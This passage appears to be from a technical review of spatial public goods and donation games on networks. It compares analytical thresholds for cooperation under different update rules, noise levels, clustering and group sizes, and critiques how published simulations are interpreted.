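The distance matters because a cooperator helps the players it plays with, and one of them may be its competitor. In a donation game between neighbours on the square lattice, a cooperator helps its competitor under pairwise comparison but not under death–birth. Ohtsuki and colleagues derived the best-known result for this game in 2006. On a large network where everyone has k neighbours, the death–birth rule favours cooperation if β/γ is greater than k. Pairwise comparison never favours it if γ is positive.

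### Overlap raises the death–birth threshold

Even with random copying, nearby players tend to be alike because they have often copied from the same source, so a cooperator has more cooperators around it than a defector does. In Wang and Su's equations for large regular networks, when a cooperator and a defector compete under the death–birth rule, each game with a nearest neighbour gives the cooperator an average advantage of β/k. On the square lattice, games with players two steps away give it no advantage on average. The competitor is one of those players, and the benefit it receives from the cooperator cancels the cooperator's benefit from having more cooperators nearby. The cooperator loses γ in every game.

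These averages are enough to derive the threshold for both versions of the game on the square lattice:

- **Focal version:** The cooperator plays four games, all with nearest neighbours. Its advantage is 4 × β/4 = β and its cost is 4γ, so β/γ must exceed 4. In terms of the public goods game, r must exceed 5/2.
- **Overlapping version:** The cooperator plays 20 games, of which eight are with nearest neighbours. Its advantage is 8 × β/4 = 2β and its cost is 20γ, so β/γ must exceed 10 and r must exceed 25/7, or about 3.57.

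Overlap raises the threshold because it adds 12 games in which the cooperator pays the cost and gains nothing relative to its competitor.

Li, Wu and Wang (2013), in *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each*, derived the general form of the second result, r > G²/(G + 2). They used the pair approximation, which tracks how often two neighbours have each combination of strategies and assumes the network has no loops. Simulations with 400 players matched the rule. They conclude that population structure relaxes the dilemma without any additional mechanism, because G²/(G + 2) is always smaller than G. This is correct in comparison with random groups, but the focal version has an even lower threshold of G/2.

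The pair approximation leaves out triangles, which occur when two neighbours of a player are also neighbours of each other. Triangles turn some of the additional games into games with nearest neighbours. On the kagome lattice, 12 of a player's 20 games are with neighbours, so the cooperator's advantage is 3β instead of 2β and the threshold falls to 25/8. Let C be the clustering coefficient, the fraction of pairs of a player's neighbours who are neighbours of each other. The general formula, which Wang and Su credit to Su and colleagues' *Spatial reciprocity in the evolution of cooperation* (2019), is:

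r > G² / [(G − 2)C + G + 2]

| Large regular network | G | C | Pairwise comparison, both versions | Death–birth, focal | Death–birth, overlapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring with two neighbours each | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 9/5 = 1.8 |
| Square lattice, four neighbours | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 25/7 ≈ 3.57 |
| Kagome lattice | 5 | 1/3 | 5 | 2.5 | 25/8 ≈ 3.13 |
| Square lattice, eight neighbours | 9 | 3/7 | 9 | 4.5 | 81/14 ≈ 5.79 |

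Wang and Su report the overlapping values for the two square lattices, and the other entries follow from the formulas. Clustering can narrow the gap between the two versions, but since C cannot exceed 1, the threshold in the overlapping version cannot fall below G/2, the value for the focal version.

Under pairwise comparison, the threshold is G in both versions. A player now competes with a nearest neighbour, and contributions from other players one or two steps away give it no advantage on average. Only the net cost γ remains, and it falls to zero at r = G. Cooperation is therefore favoured only when a player's own share of the return on its contribution exceeds the contribution.

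Small populations have higher thresholds. For pairwise comparison on a regular network of N players, Wang and Su give a threshold of G(N − 1)/(N − G), and the focal version has the same formula. On a lattice of five by five sites, the threshold is 6, compared with 5 in a very large population. The threshold becomes infinite when N equals G, because all players then belong to the same groups and defectors always earn more.

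### Groups smaller than the neighbourhood

Han, Chen and Szolnoki (2024), in *When selection pays*, studied players who form groups with only some of their neighbours. Each player has k neighbours and forms every possible group of n players that consists of itself and n − 1 of them. Its payoff comes only from these groups and not from those that its neighbours form. Using the pair approximation, they found that the death–birth rule favours cooperation when:

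r > kn / (k + n − 1)

With four neighbours, the threshold is 1.6 for groups of two, 2 for groups of three, 2.29 for groups of four and 2.5 for groups of five. With eight neighbours and groups of five, it is 10/3. When Han and colleagues solved their equation numerically for this case, defectors took over at r = 3.33 and cooperators at r = 3.34. This agreement confirms the algebra but doesn't test the pair approximation, because the numerical solution uses the same equation.

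Han and colleagues conclude that restricted groups offer better conditions for cooperation, since their threshold is always below the one that Li and colleagues found. However, their threshold is lower even when n = k + 1 and each group contains the whole neighbourhood. In that case, with four neighbours, the threshold is 2.5, compared with 3.57 in Li and colleagues' model. The difference arises because Han and colleagues' model leaves out the groups that other players form.

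The threshold for r rises with n only because the same r corresponds to different benefits and costs in groups of different sizes. All of a player's partners are its neighbours, so its payoff is the sum of its payoffs from donation games with them. Converting Han and colleagues' threshold into β and γ gives β/γ = k for every n, which is the 2006 rule for pairwise games. The threshold for the normalised synergy factor, r/n, instead falls as groups grow, from 0.8 in groups of two to 0.5 in groups of five when k = 4.

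### Returns that grow or shrink

Li and colleagues also studied nonlinear games in which each further contributor adds δ times as much as the one before. (This δ is not the strength of selection.) The first contributor adds b to the pool, and the ratio b/c takes the place of r. On a ring where everyone has two neighbours, the death–birth rule favours cooperation when:

b/c > 18 / (3δ² + 4δ + 3)

This gives 1.99 for δ = 0.9, 1.8 for the linear game and 1.63 for δ = 1.1. The differences grow when players have more neighbours. In calculations for 5,000 players, Li and colleagues found that the threshold rises much faster with the number of neighbours at δ = 0.95 than in the linear game. At δ = 1.05, it first rises and then falls towards zero, so a moderate number of neighbours is worst for cooperation. With stronger synergy, the threshold falls steadily as the number of neighbours increases.

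The threshold falls towards zero partly because it is expressed as b/c, which describes only the first contribution. At δ = 1.05, the fiftieth contribution is worth about 11 times as much as the first. A low threshold in a large group therefore doesn't mean that cooperation evolves with hardly any benefit.

In the linear game, selection favours a lone cooperator among defectors exactly when it opposes a lone defector among cooperators. Nonlinear returns make these two conditions differ. With diminishing returns, cooperators can invade at a lower b/c than they need to resist defectors, while with increasing returns they need a higher b/c to invade than to resist.

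Li and colleagues summarize their results for growing returns by saying that synergistic interactions "work with strangers but not with neighbors". One of their explanations compares weak synergy with the snowdrift game, in which cooperators and defectors coexist in a well-mixed population, but that comparison suits shrinking returns better. If i other members contribute, a player gains bδⁱ/G − c by contributing too. When δ is above 1, this gain rises with i, so a well-mixed population moves towards all cooperators or all defectors. Their other explanation, that late contributions become very large in big groups, doesn't have this problem.

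### Thresholds on any network

Wang and Su's three-step method gives the threshold for cooperation in the game with overlapping groups on any network. A player's payoff is the average of its payoffs from its groups, unless stated otherwise.

First, it measures how alike any two players are. A player's current strategy came from a neighbour, who got it from another neighbour, and so on. Traced backwards, its origin moves over the network at random. The paths of two players eventually meet at a common source, and the sooner they meet, the more likely the two players are to have the same strategy. The coalescence time τᵢⱼ measures how far back the meeting lies for players i and j. It is zero if i and j are the same player. Otherwise:

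τᵢⱼ = 1 + ½(average τ between j and i's neighbours) + ½(average τ between i and j's neighbours)

There is one such equation for every pair of players, so a network of eight players gives 28 equations.

Second, the method uses the coalescence times to calculate how much more of the public good reaches a cooperator than a competing defector. This calculation includes players two steps away and accounts for the size of each group. Third, the method averages over all pairs of competitors, who are neighbours under pairwise comparison and two steps apart under death–birth. The threshold is the difference in what the competitors contribute divided by the difference in what they receive per unit of r. Computing time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, and Wang and Su applied the method to networks of up to 643 players.

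By symmetry, a star with n leaves has only two unknown coalescence times, (3n − 1)/(n + 1) between the hub and a leaf and 4n/(n + 1) between two leaves. Under pairwise-comparison updating, the threshold is 4.64 with nine leaves and approaches 4 as the star grows. Under death–birth updating, it is exactly 4 for a star of any size.

Under death–birth updating, the hub always replaces a leaf that dies, because the leaf has no other neighbour. Payoffs therefore matter only when the hub dies and the leaves compete to replace it. All leaves receive the same share of the hub's group and the same benefit from the hub's contribution to their two-player groups, so their payoffs differ only through their own contributions. A cooperating leaf pays 2c, one contribution to each of its two groups, and gets back rc/2 from its own group, so it earns more than a defecting leaf when r exceeds 4.

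Other cooperators therefore do not lower the threshold on a star. As the star grows, the leaf's return from the hub's group approaches zero, and r = 4 becomes exactly the point at which a leaf gets back as much as it contributes. In a donation game, a cooperating leaf gets nothing back from its own contribution, and donation games on a star never favour cooperation.

Wang and Su also used the method to study clustering on networks of 100 players with an average of four neighbours each. They started from a ring with many triangles and rewired its connections at random. More clustering noticeably lowered the threshold only under death–birth, and it raised the threshold under pairwise comparison with summed payoffs.

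### Do group games favour cooperation almost everywhere?

Wang and Su calculated the thresholds for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players. They also included the birth–death rule, under which players reproduce in proportion to their fitness and replace a random neighbour.

| Update rule | Group game: threshold for r between 0 and 30 | Donation game: networks that can favour cooperation |
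|---|---|---|
| Pairwise comparison | 98.64% | None |
| Death–birth | 99.12% | 48.48% |
| Birth–death | 99.06% | None |

Nearly all the remaining networks have thresholds above 30 in the group game. The only ones that never favour cooperation are complete networks, in which every player neighbours every other. Wang and Su conclude that group games have a fundamental advantage over pairwise games and stress that it holds under all three rules.

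Wang and Su have changed their explanation of this advantage. In *Spatial public goods games on any population structure* (2024), an earlier version of the same work, they attributed it to interactions with second neighbours. In the 2026 version, they attribute it mainly to "self-reciprocity", the share rc/G that a contributor gets back from its own contribution. They acknowledge that once r exceeds G, the game may no longer be a social dilemma.

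They argue that self-reciprocity alone is not enough. On a complete network, where all players belong to the same groups, imitation works against cooperation however large r is. The return on a contribution can appear as a difference between neighbours' payoffs only if the network separates the groups. They write that evolution can therefore "hinder cooperation that rational individuals might otherwise pursue".

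The new explanation fits the results for regular networks better than the old one. Under pairwise comparison, second neighbours give cooperators no advantage on regular networks, and the threshold in a large population is the point at which players get back from their own contribution as much as they put in. But the new explanation also undermines the comparison with donation games. No group in these networks has more than eight members, so at any r above 8 players in every group get back more from their own contribution than they put in, yet the count includes thresholds up to 30. In a donation game, γ is positive by definition. Raising r from 1 to G in a group game takes β/γ from 1 to infinity, so the full range of donation games corresponds to values of r below G, and a threshold above G has no counterpart among them.

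The smallest network in the count that can favour cooperation is a line of three players. Under pairwise comparison, its threshold is r = 60/7, or about 8.6. Contributing increases each player's own payoff once r exceeds 2.4, so at r = 5 selection opposes cooperation even though all three players would gain by contributing.

The comparison can even reverse, as it does for eight players at the corners of a cube, each with three neighbours. Groups have four members, so the dilemma ends at r = 4. Under death–birth updating, the overlapping game favours cooperation when r exceeds 6. The donation game does so when β/γ exceeds 9, which corresponds to r = 3 in the focal version. The pairwise game therefore favours cooperation within the dilemma, while the overlapping game does so only outside it. Both results would count as successes in Wang and Su's comparison.

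Some networks favour cooperation in a group game even when contributing lowers a player's own payoff. If two large stars are joined at their hubs, the threshold under death–birth updating is 20/11, or about 1.82. A hub recovers its contribution only above r = 2 and a leaf only above r = 4, so between 1.82 and 2 selection favours cooperation even though every player loses by contributing. If payoffs are summed over a player's groups, the threshold approaches 1, the lowest value at which cooperation benefits the group. A hub surrounded by cooperating leaves then collects a very large total payoff, which helps its strategy spread to the other star.

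Finding out how common such cases are would require comparing each of the 12,111 thresholds with the value of r at which contributors on that network get back what they put in, which the cut-off at 30 doesn't do. The count shows that a large enough r favours cooperation on every network except the complete ones, which is not obvious for players who only imitate, but it doesn't show that group games resolve the dilemma more often than pairwise games.

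The same problem affects Wang and Su's results for four real networks. They calculated thresholds under all three update rules, with averaged and with summed payoffs, and divided each threshold by the average number of neighbours.

| Network | Players | Threshold for r, divided by average number of neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Alliances between tribes in New Guinea | 16 | 1.83–2.33 |
| Preferred working partners in an Australian school class | 29 | 1.44–2.13 |
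| Feeding relations in the Florida Everglades | 69 | 1.37–2.03 |
| Physical contact between barn swallows | 17 | 1.58–2.24 |

Wang and Su call these conditions relaxed because donation games on the same networks either never favour cooperation or need a far higher benefit-to-cost ratio. For the barn swallows, that ratio must be at least 8.94 times the average number of neighbours.

The tribes have 7.25 neighbours on average, so their thresholds lie between about 13.3 and 16.9. If everyone in a group of size G contributes, the members put in Gc in total and get back rc in total, counting only what each receives from their own contribution. Over a whole network, these returns therefore match the contributions when r equals the average group size, which is 8.25 for the tribes. All the tribes' thresholds are well above that, and the highest exceeds the size of any group that 16 tribes could form.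 Wang and Su note that these networks favour cooperation less than regular ones do, and that networks alone cannot fully explain cooperation.

### Zero noise and very large noise

Takiguchi and Nemoto analysed the focal version without assuming weak selection. Their approximate master equations track the fraction of players with each combination of strategy and number of cooperating neighbours, which makes ten fractions when each player has four neighbours. They derived the equations for an infinite network without loops and compared them with simulations of 100,000 players on random networks where everyone has four neighbours. The equations have no general analytical solution, but they become tractable when the noise K is zero or very large.

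When the noise K is very large, cooperators take over if r exceeds k + 1, which equals G, and die out if r is lower. The two strategies never coexist. Takiguchi and Nemoto obtained the same boundary for the overlapping version, which agrees with the weak-selection result for pairwise comparison. In a donation game with a positive cost, cooperators die out at this level of noise no matter how large the benefit is.

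Without noise, only the order of the payoffs matters. In the focal version with four neighbours, a cooperator earns more than a defector with the same number of cooperating neighbours if r exceeds 5. If the cooperator has one more cooperating neighbour than the defector, this threshold falls to 2.5, and with two more it falls to 5/3. The payoff order doesn't change between these values, so the fraction of cooperators can change only in jumps. In both the equations and the simulations, cooperators survived above r = 2.5, and their fraction jumped again at r = 5.

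Defectors never disappeared, however large r was. A lone defector among cooperators earns c more than each of its neighbours, so a neighbour eventually copies it. If r exceeds 5, the two defectors then earn less than the cooperators around them, and one defector switches back to cooperating. The defector's position therefore wanders over the network. When two such defectors meet, they merge, so the number of defectors falls in inverse proportion to time until one is left. In the overlapping version, this happens only for r between 25/4 and 25/3, a range that Szolnoki and colleagues had classified as one where only cooperators remain. Above 25/3, even a lone defector disappears.

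These results for zero noise don't hold on the square lattice, which has many short loops. In Flores and colleagues' simulations there, cooperators in the focal version died out at r = 4. Even on random networks, the equations did not predict a sharp boundary near r = 4 that appeared in the simulations at low noise.

Weak-selection thresholds have the opposite limitation, as they become less accurate when selection is stronger. Wang and Su tested theirs on irregular networks and found them accurate at δ = 0.1, with modest deviations at δ = 0.25. For averaged payoffs, δ = 0.25 corresponds to a noise level of K = 4, which in groups of five is equivalent to K = 20 with summed payoffs. Lattice simulations with summed payoffs typically use K = 0.5 or less. At such low noise, payoffs strongly influence which clusters form, and cooperators can survive at values of r well below G.

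## Simulations of noise: pairwise play against group play

Weak-selection formulas put the threshold for cooperation under the Fermi rule at r = G, which is 5 on the square lattice. With less noise, cooperators survive well below that. *Correlation of positive and negative reciprocity fails to confer an evolutionary advantage* (Szolnoki and Perc, 2013) gives the standard result for overlapping groups with summed payoffs at noise level K = 0.5. Cooperators survive when r exceeds 3.74, coexist with defectors up to r = 5.49 and take over the lattice above that. These thresholds change with the noise, and on some lattices they change differently in group play than in pairwise play, which is the best-known simulation evidence that groups affect the outcome.

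### The benchmark on the square lattice

The two thresholds are about 0.75 and 1.10 in terms of the normalised synergy factor r/G. *Conditional strategies and the evolution of cooperation in spatial public goods games* (2012) gives the lower one more precisely, as r = 3.748. Perc and colleagues (2017) treat this lower threshold as the line between harsh and lenient conditions for cooperation, and papers that add further strategies choose values of r on either side of it. For example, Szolnoki and Perc tested rewards and punishment at r = 2.5, where cooperators die out without these incentives, and at r = 4.5, where they survive without them.

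The payoffs at the edge of a cluster would not have predicted either threshold. In the overlapping version, a cooperator earns more than the defector facing it above r = 2.27 at a flat front and above r = 3.13 at a corner, yet cooperators die out at r = 3.5. Defectors persist between r = 5 and r = 5.49, even though contributors get back more than they put in. In this range, a lone defector among cooperators still earns more than each of its neighbours, for example 20.8 against 18.9 at r = 5.2.

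Both transitions are continuous. As r falls towards 3.74, the fraction of cooperators shrinks smoothly to zero, and as r rises towards 5.49, the fraction of defectors does the same. In random groups, by contrast, the population jumps from all defectors to all cooperators at r = 5. A continuous transition is hard to locate precisely because one strategy is rare just before the threshold and can disappear by chance.

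Physicists place such transitions in the directed percolation class. Like infections, processes in this class spread between neighbours, die out locally and cannot restart once they have died out everywhere. Near extinction, they all follow the same power laws, whatever their rules. On a two-dimensional lattice, the surviving fraction is proportional to the distance from the threshold raised to the power 0.584, so when r moves ten times closer to the threshold, the rare strategy's share falls by a factor of about four.

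In *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, Szabó and Tőke found that the extinctions of cooperators and of defectors in a pairwise game both belong to the directed percolation universality class. *Punish, but not too hard* (2010) reports exponents of 0.595 and 0.625 for a spatial public goods game with punishment, close to the directed percolation value of 0.584.

The directed percolation class is so broad that belonging to it does not distinguish group play from pairwise play. *Directed percolation in higher-order social dilemmas* (Villegas and Meloni, 2026) compared a two-player game on the edges of a triangular lattice with a three-player game on its triangles, varying S, the payoff of a cooperator whose partners all defect. Cooperators survived only above S = 0.038 in the two-player game and S = 0.262 in the three-player game, but the exponents of both games matched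 those of directed percolation.

Their three-player game is not a sum of pairwise games. At its threshold, a cooperator earns 0.262 with no cooperating partners and 1 with two. If the game were a sum of pairwise games, a cooperator with one cooperating partner would earn the midpoint, 0.63, but it earns 0.25. Even a game that cannot be split into pairs can therefore follow the same power laws near extinction. Villegas and Meloni expect this whenever interactions are short-range, the extinct state is the only stable one of its kind, and the model has no special symmetry, conserved quantity or permanent differences between sites. Any effect of groups must lie in where the thresholds are and how they respond to noise.

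### Noise in pairwise play

In *Phase diagrams for an evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma game on two-dimensional lattices*, Szabó, Vukov and Szolnoki studied the weak prisoner's dilemma, where b is a defector's payoff against a cooperator. They looked for the highest b at which cooperators survive, using lattices with 400 to 2,000 sites per side on which every player has four neighbours.

On the square lattice, this limit was highest at a noise of about K = 0.32. It fell to 1, where the temptation to defect disappears, both as the noise approached zero and as it became very large. Moderate noise therefore helps cooperators. On the kagome lattice, which has many triangles, the limit rose steadily as the noise fell and reached 3/2 at K = 0.

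Vukov, Szabó and Szolnoki, in *Cooperation in noisy case*, explain how triangles let cooperators spread without noise:

1. Suppose that three cooperators form a triangle surrounded by defectors. Each cooperator earns 2, and each defector next to one of them earns b.
2. Since b is less than 2, one of these defectors copies the cooperator beside it. These two cooperators belong to a second triangle, whose third corner is still a defector.
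3. That defector now earns 2b from its two cooperating neighbours, while the original cooperator earns 3. If b is below 3/2, the defector copies the original cooperator and the second triangle is complete.

The process then repeats from the new triangle. It stops where two branches of cooperators approach each other, because a defector between them can exploit both. On a lattice without triangles, these stable trios cannot form, and cooperators depend on defectors occasionally making the mistake of copying a neighbour who earns less.

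The triangles must also connect with one another. Szabó and colleagues tested a lattice of foursomes, in which each player is linked to the other three members and to one outsider. Its clustering coefficient is 1/2, higher than the kagome lattice's 1/3, but triangles in different foursomes share no players. The results were almost the same as on the square lattice. When they linked diagonal neighbours on the square lattice, which creates connected triangles, the noise dependence resembled that of the kagome lattice.

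### Noise in group play

Szolnoki and colleagues asked whether group games depend on triangles in the same way. They ran simulations for up to 100,000 Monte Carlo steps on lattices with 400 to 1,600 sites per side (up to 2.56 million players). On each network, they compared two-player public goods games between each pair of neighbours (G = 2) with games in the standard overlapping groups. The table gives the noise at which cooperators survive at the lowest r.

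| Network | Connected triangles | Best noise in pairwise play | Larger group size | Best noise in group play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice | No | Intermediate | 5 | Near zero |
| Honeycomb lattice | No | Intermediate | 4 | Near zero |
| Random network, four neighbours each | No | Intermediate | 5 | Near zero |
| Triangular lattice | Yes | Near zero | 7 | Near zero |

In pairwise play on the square lattice, the lower threshold dips at intermediate noise and returns to r = G at both extremes. In groups of five, the threshold keeps falling as noise approaches zero.

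Other simulations of groups of five on the square lattice cover higher noise. *The Role of Noise in the Spatial Public Goods Game* (Javarone and Battiston, 2016) reports 100 runs with 10,000 players at each setting. The range of coexistence narrowed from r = 3.75–5.5 at K = 0.5 to the single point r = 5 at K = 10, which agrees with the weak-selection threshold. *Cooperation and competition between pair and multi-player social games in spatial populations* (Szolnoki and Chen, 2021) covers an intermediate noise level. Multiplying all group payoffs by 0.266, which has the same effect as raising K from 0.5 to about 1.9, raised the lower threshold from r = 3.74 to r = 4.33.

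Noise has less effect when only some players are noisy. Javarone and Battiston mixed players who imitate at K = 0.5 with players who copy at random, regardless of payoffs. Cooperators and defectors still coexisted over some range of r when only about 3 per cent of players responded to payoffs.

### Comparing pairs and groups at the same r/G

Szolnoki and colleagues also found that larger groups on the square lattice sustain some cooperation at a lower r/G than pairs do, but need a slightly higher r/G for full cooperation. Both differences held at almost every noise level.

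Part of the advantage of group play at low r/G comes from using r/G as the scale. At r/G = 0.75, contributing 1 loses the contributor 0.25 in a group of any size, but it gives 0.75 to one other player in a pair and to each of four others in a group of five. In donation-game terms, β/γ is 3 for the pair and 12 for the group, so cooperation is much easier in the group at the same r/G.

Cooperation still seems to survive at a lower β/γ in group play than in pairwise play. Szolnoki and Chen report that cooperators in the weak dilemma on the square lattice die out at a temptation of 1.0655 when K = 0.5. A donation game with that temptation and a payoff of 1 for mutual cooperation has a β/γ of about 16. It is slightly harsher than the weak dilemma, because a cooperator who meets a defector loses γ instead of earning zero. Cooperators in pairwise play at this noise should therefore need a ratio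 above 16, whereas the group game at r = 3.74 has a ratio of about 12.

This comparison is rough because K = 0.5 represents a different amount of noise relative to the payoffs in each game. The result also depends on the update rule. Under death–birth updating with weak selection, overlapping groups raised the required ratio on the square lattice from 4 to 10.

The higher requirement for full cooperation fits the payoffs of a lone defector among cooperators. In pairwise play on the square lattice, the defector earns more than its neighbours until r/G reaches 4/3. In overlapping groups of five, it earns more until r/G reaches 5/3, so the last defectors are harder to remove.

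Szolnoki and Chen also let the two kinds of play compete on one lattice of 600 by 600 sites. Each player had a strategy and a preference for pairs or groups, and could copy either from a neighbour. Players who preferred pairs played the weak dilemma with each neighbour. Those who preferred groups played public goods games with neighbours who also preferred groups, and the weak dilemma with the rest. Szolnoki and Chen scaled the public goods payoffs by 0.266 to make average earnings comparable.

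At a temptation of 1.03, only cooperators and defectors who preferred pairs survived when r was below 3.57. All four types coexisted between 3.57 and 3.92. Increasing r further eliminated cooperation, which returned only at much higher values, where players who preferred groups took over. Cooperation disappears in the intermediate range because cooperators who prefer groups earn enough to displace those who prefer pairs, but cannot survive against defectors who also prefer groups until r exceeds 4.33.

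### Do shared groups act as triangles?

Szolnoki and colleagues attribute the different noise dependence to players who share a group without being neighbours. On the square lattice, eight of a player's twelve partners are not its neighbours. A player's northern and eastern neighbours, for example, are not linked to each other, but they play together in two groups, so all three players affect one another's payoffs. Such trios cover the whole lattice, and Szolnoki and colleagues regard them as effective triangles that play the same role as real ones.

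Players who share a group without being neighbours cannot copy each other, but the spread of cooperation from triangle to triangle on the kagome lattice does not rely on such copying. The last defector in a triangle copies the original cooperator, who would also be its neighbour on the square lattice. The third side of the triangle is needed only so that the two new cooperators support each other, and a shared group provides that support. The match is still inexact because each player's payoff also depends on many partners outside the trio.

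The triangular lattice served as a control. It already has connected triangles, so larger groups should not change how cooperation responds to noise. As expected, zero noise remained the best level when G increased from 2 to 7, although the thresholds moved. This agrees with the explanation but is a weak test of it, because the triangular lattice would give the same result if large groups favoured low noise for some other reason.

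A sharper test keeps the group size and removes the overlap. *Effects of inhomogeneous activity of players and noise on cooperation* (Guan, Wu and Wang, 2007) includes such a test as a baseline for a different question, simulating the focal version with groups of five on a square lattice of 100 by 100 sites. The results matched the pattern of pairwise play. At r = 4.8, cooperation was highest at intermediate noise, and at K = 0.01 cooperators survived only above r = 5, as in random groups. Groups of five therefore do not make zero noise the best level for cooperation unless players also receive payoffs from their neighbours' groups.

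The payoff calculations predict Guan and colleagues' result, because the focal version is a donation game between neighbours. The overlapping version is also a set of donation games, so Szolnoki and colleagues were in effect comparing play with four partners and play with twelve on the square lattice.

### Do differences between lattices disappear?

In their 2013 review, Perc and colleagues draw the stronger conclusion that in group play, topological differences between lattices "become void" and noise plays "at most a side role" because it doesn't change the outcome qualitatively.

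In simulations of group play on all four networks, the r that cooperators needed to survive was lowest when noise was close to zero, whether or not the network had triangles. But when Flores and colleagues compared lattices with the same G, more clustering raised cooperation in some conditions and lowered it in others. Shared groups add links on every lattice, but which links they add and how often those links are used differ between lattices.

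Noise can also determine whether cooperators survive. On the square lattice at r = 4, they survive at K = 0.5, where the threshold is 3.74, but die out at K = 1.9, where it is 4.33. Only the shape of the noise dependence is the same across the networks.

### Where simulations mislead

Simulations can locate a threshold precisely for a given network, update rule and noise level, as the agreement on 3.74 to 3.75 shows, but they cannot prove what happens in an infinite population or as the noise approaches zero. Researchers can only extrapolate to those limits from the cases they have run.

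In small populations, strategies can appear to coexist when they do not. At K = 50, every run of Javarone and Battiston's simulation with 10,000 players ended with a single strategy. Near r = 5, which strategy survived was random, so the average over a hundred runs was an intermediate fraction of cooperators that no single run had settled at. The spread between runs is needed to distinguish this result from coexistence.

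Chance extinction is the opposite error. Close to the threshold, the number of cooperators is small and fluctuates strongly, so they can die out on a small lattice even when they would survive on a large one. To avoid this, Szolnoki and Perc used lattices of up to 7,200 sites per side. Vukov and colleagues needed up to four million players and a million steps for pairwise games on random networks.

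In a short run, a slow decline in defectors can look like a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors. Takiguchi and Nemoto found such a decline above r = 5 without noise. It implies that about 30 times as many defectors remain after 5,000 steps as after 150,000, the run length they used to measure cooperation there.

Run length may also explain a disagreement about whether cooperators survive at zero noise. Takiguchi and Nemoto found that they survive above r = 2.5, in runs of 5,000 steps at exactly K = 0. In Vukov and colleagues' pairwise simulations on the same type of random network, cooperators disappeared as K approached zero. Approximations based on clusters of five or eight players wrongly predicted survival, and only a cluster of eleven correctly predicted their disappearance. The two games differ slightly, and at exactly K = 0 players never make the rare mistakes that might slowly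 eliminate cooperators. Longer runs of the focal version at very small positive K could show whether cooperators last.

Updating all players at once can even change whether noise raises or lowers cooperation. At r = 6, Guan and colleagues found that cooperation fell steadily as noise increased when everyone updated together. When players updated one at a time, cooperation was lowest at intermediate noise and recovered at higher levels. At r = 4.8, cooperation was highest at intermediate noise under both procedures, so the comparison between the focal and overlapping versions doesn't depend on the update procedure.

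The starting arrangement matters little in the basic game with two strategies, provided the lattice is large. With three or more strategies, some combinations need time and space to form before they can compete. Perc and colleagues (2017) give an example with cooperators, defectors and players who pay into a fund for punishing defectors. On a lattice of 390 by 390 sites, a random start ended with only punishers. With the same settings, a specially arranged start led to the correct outcome, in which all three strategies coexist lastingly.

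## Simulations of group size

Published simulations seem to give conflicting results on whether larger groups help cooperation. Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators need a larger synergy factor to survive in larger groups, while Szolnoki and Perc (2011), in *Group-size effects on the evolution of cooperation*, found that large groups strongly promote cooperation. The results differ partly because Hauert and Szabó compared values of r, while Szolnoki and Perc compared values of r/G. They also depend on how many other players each player can copy.

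### Three yardsticks

Hauert and Szabó varied the group size and the number of neighbours. On the square lattice, players had four neighbours, or eight counting the diagonal ones. They had six on another lattice, which Hauert and Szabó call honeycomb but most papers call triangular. Players met either in pairs, with a randomly chosen neighbour, or in a group with all their neighbours. The table gives the approximate r above which cooperators survived, with the corresponding values of r/G and the ratio β/γ of the equivalent donation game.

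| Game | Neighbours | Threshold for r | r/G | β/γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 6 | 1.675 | 0.84 | 5.2 |
| Pairs, square lattice | 8 | 1.735 | 0.87 | 6.5 |
| Groups of five, square lattice | 4 | 2.4 | 0.48 | 3.7 |
| Groups of seven | 6 | 2.75 | 0.39 | 3.9 |
| Groups of nine, square lattice | 8 | 3.265 | 0.36 | 4.6 |

The threshold for r rises from 1.735 for pairs on the square lattice to 3.265 for groups of nine, while r/G at the threshold falls from 0.87 to 0.36. The ratio β/γ falls from 6.5 to 3.7 and then rises to 4.6. Larger groups therefore make cooperation harder as measured by r and easier as measured by r/G, but have no consistent effect as measured by β/γ.

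Each scale answers a different question:

- **r** is the amount that the whole group gets from a contribution of 1.
- **r/G** shows how much a lattice helps compared with random groups, where the threshold is 1 at every group size.
- **β/γ** is the amount that the other members gain in total for each unit that the contributor loses.

A fall in r/G doesn't by itself show that larger groups make cooperation easier, because at the same r/G a contribution gives the other members a larger total benefit in a larger group. At r/G = 0.5, a contribution of 1 gives them a total of 2 in a group of five and 150 in a group of 301.

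The dip in β/γ arises because the number of neighbours changes along with the group size. Players who meet in pairs on the square lattice have eight possible partners, whereas groups of five involve only four neighbours. With eight neighbours in both cases, β/γ falls from 6.5 in pairs to 4.6 in groups of nine, and with six neighbours it falls from 5.2 to 3.9. β/γ rises with the number of neighbours whether all games are played in groups or all are played in pairs. Hauert and Szabó's explanation is that extra neighbours expose clusters of cooperators to more exploitation. Hauert likewise writes that defectors exploit larger groups more efficiently.

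These thresholds are not comparable with those from the standard overlapping version. In that version, cooperators on the square lattice need r = 3.74 in groups of five, according to Szolnoki and Chen, compared with 2.4 in Hauert and Szabó's model. Defectors disappear above r = 5.49 in the overlapping version at K = 0.5, compared with 3.1 in Hauert and Szabó's groups of five. In Hauert and Szabó's model, a randomly chosen player first decides whether to copy a neighbour and then starts a single game. All participants add the result to their average score, which resets to zero only when they change strategy. A player's score can therefore include games from before its neighbours last changed strategy, while in the overlapping version the payoff always reflects the current strategies in all five groups. Hauert and Szabó's players also never copy a neighbour with a lower score.

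### Why r rises while r/G falls

The payoffs at a flat front between cooperators and defectors explain why the effect of group size depends on the scale used. Suppose each group on a square lattice is a square block with s players on each side, so that G = s². A cooperator on the front faces a defector in the next row. In the focal version, the cooperator's group reaches one row further into the block of cooperators, so it contains s more cooperators than the defector's group, counting the cooperator itself. With c = 1, each of these s cooperators adds r/s² to the cooperator's share, for a total of r/s. The cooperator pays 1 to contribute, so it earns more than the defector if r exceeds s. The overlapping version gives the same condition.

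| Group size | r must exceed | r/G must exceed | β/γ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 (3 × 3) | 3 | 0.33 | 4 |
| 25 (5 × 5) | 5 | 0.20 | 6 |
| 441 (21 × 21) | 21 | 0.05 | 22 |

These values are calculated from the payoff formulas, whereas simulated thresholds also depend on corners, gaps and noise. They still show that r and β/γ can rise with group size while r/G falls, because the extra row of cooperators grows with the width of the group and the group grows with the square of its width.

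### Seven lattices compared

In Hauert and Szabó's simulations, the group size and the lattice changed together. Flores and colleagues studied the effect of the lattice more systematically by running the focal and overlapping versions of the game on seven lattices at K = 0.1, averaging over 100 runs of 100,000 steps.

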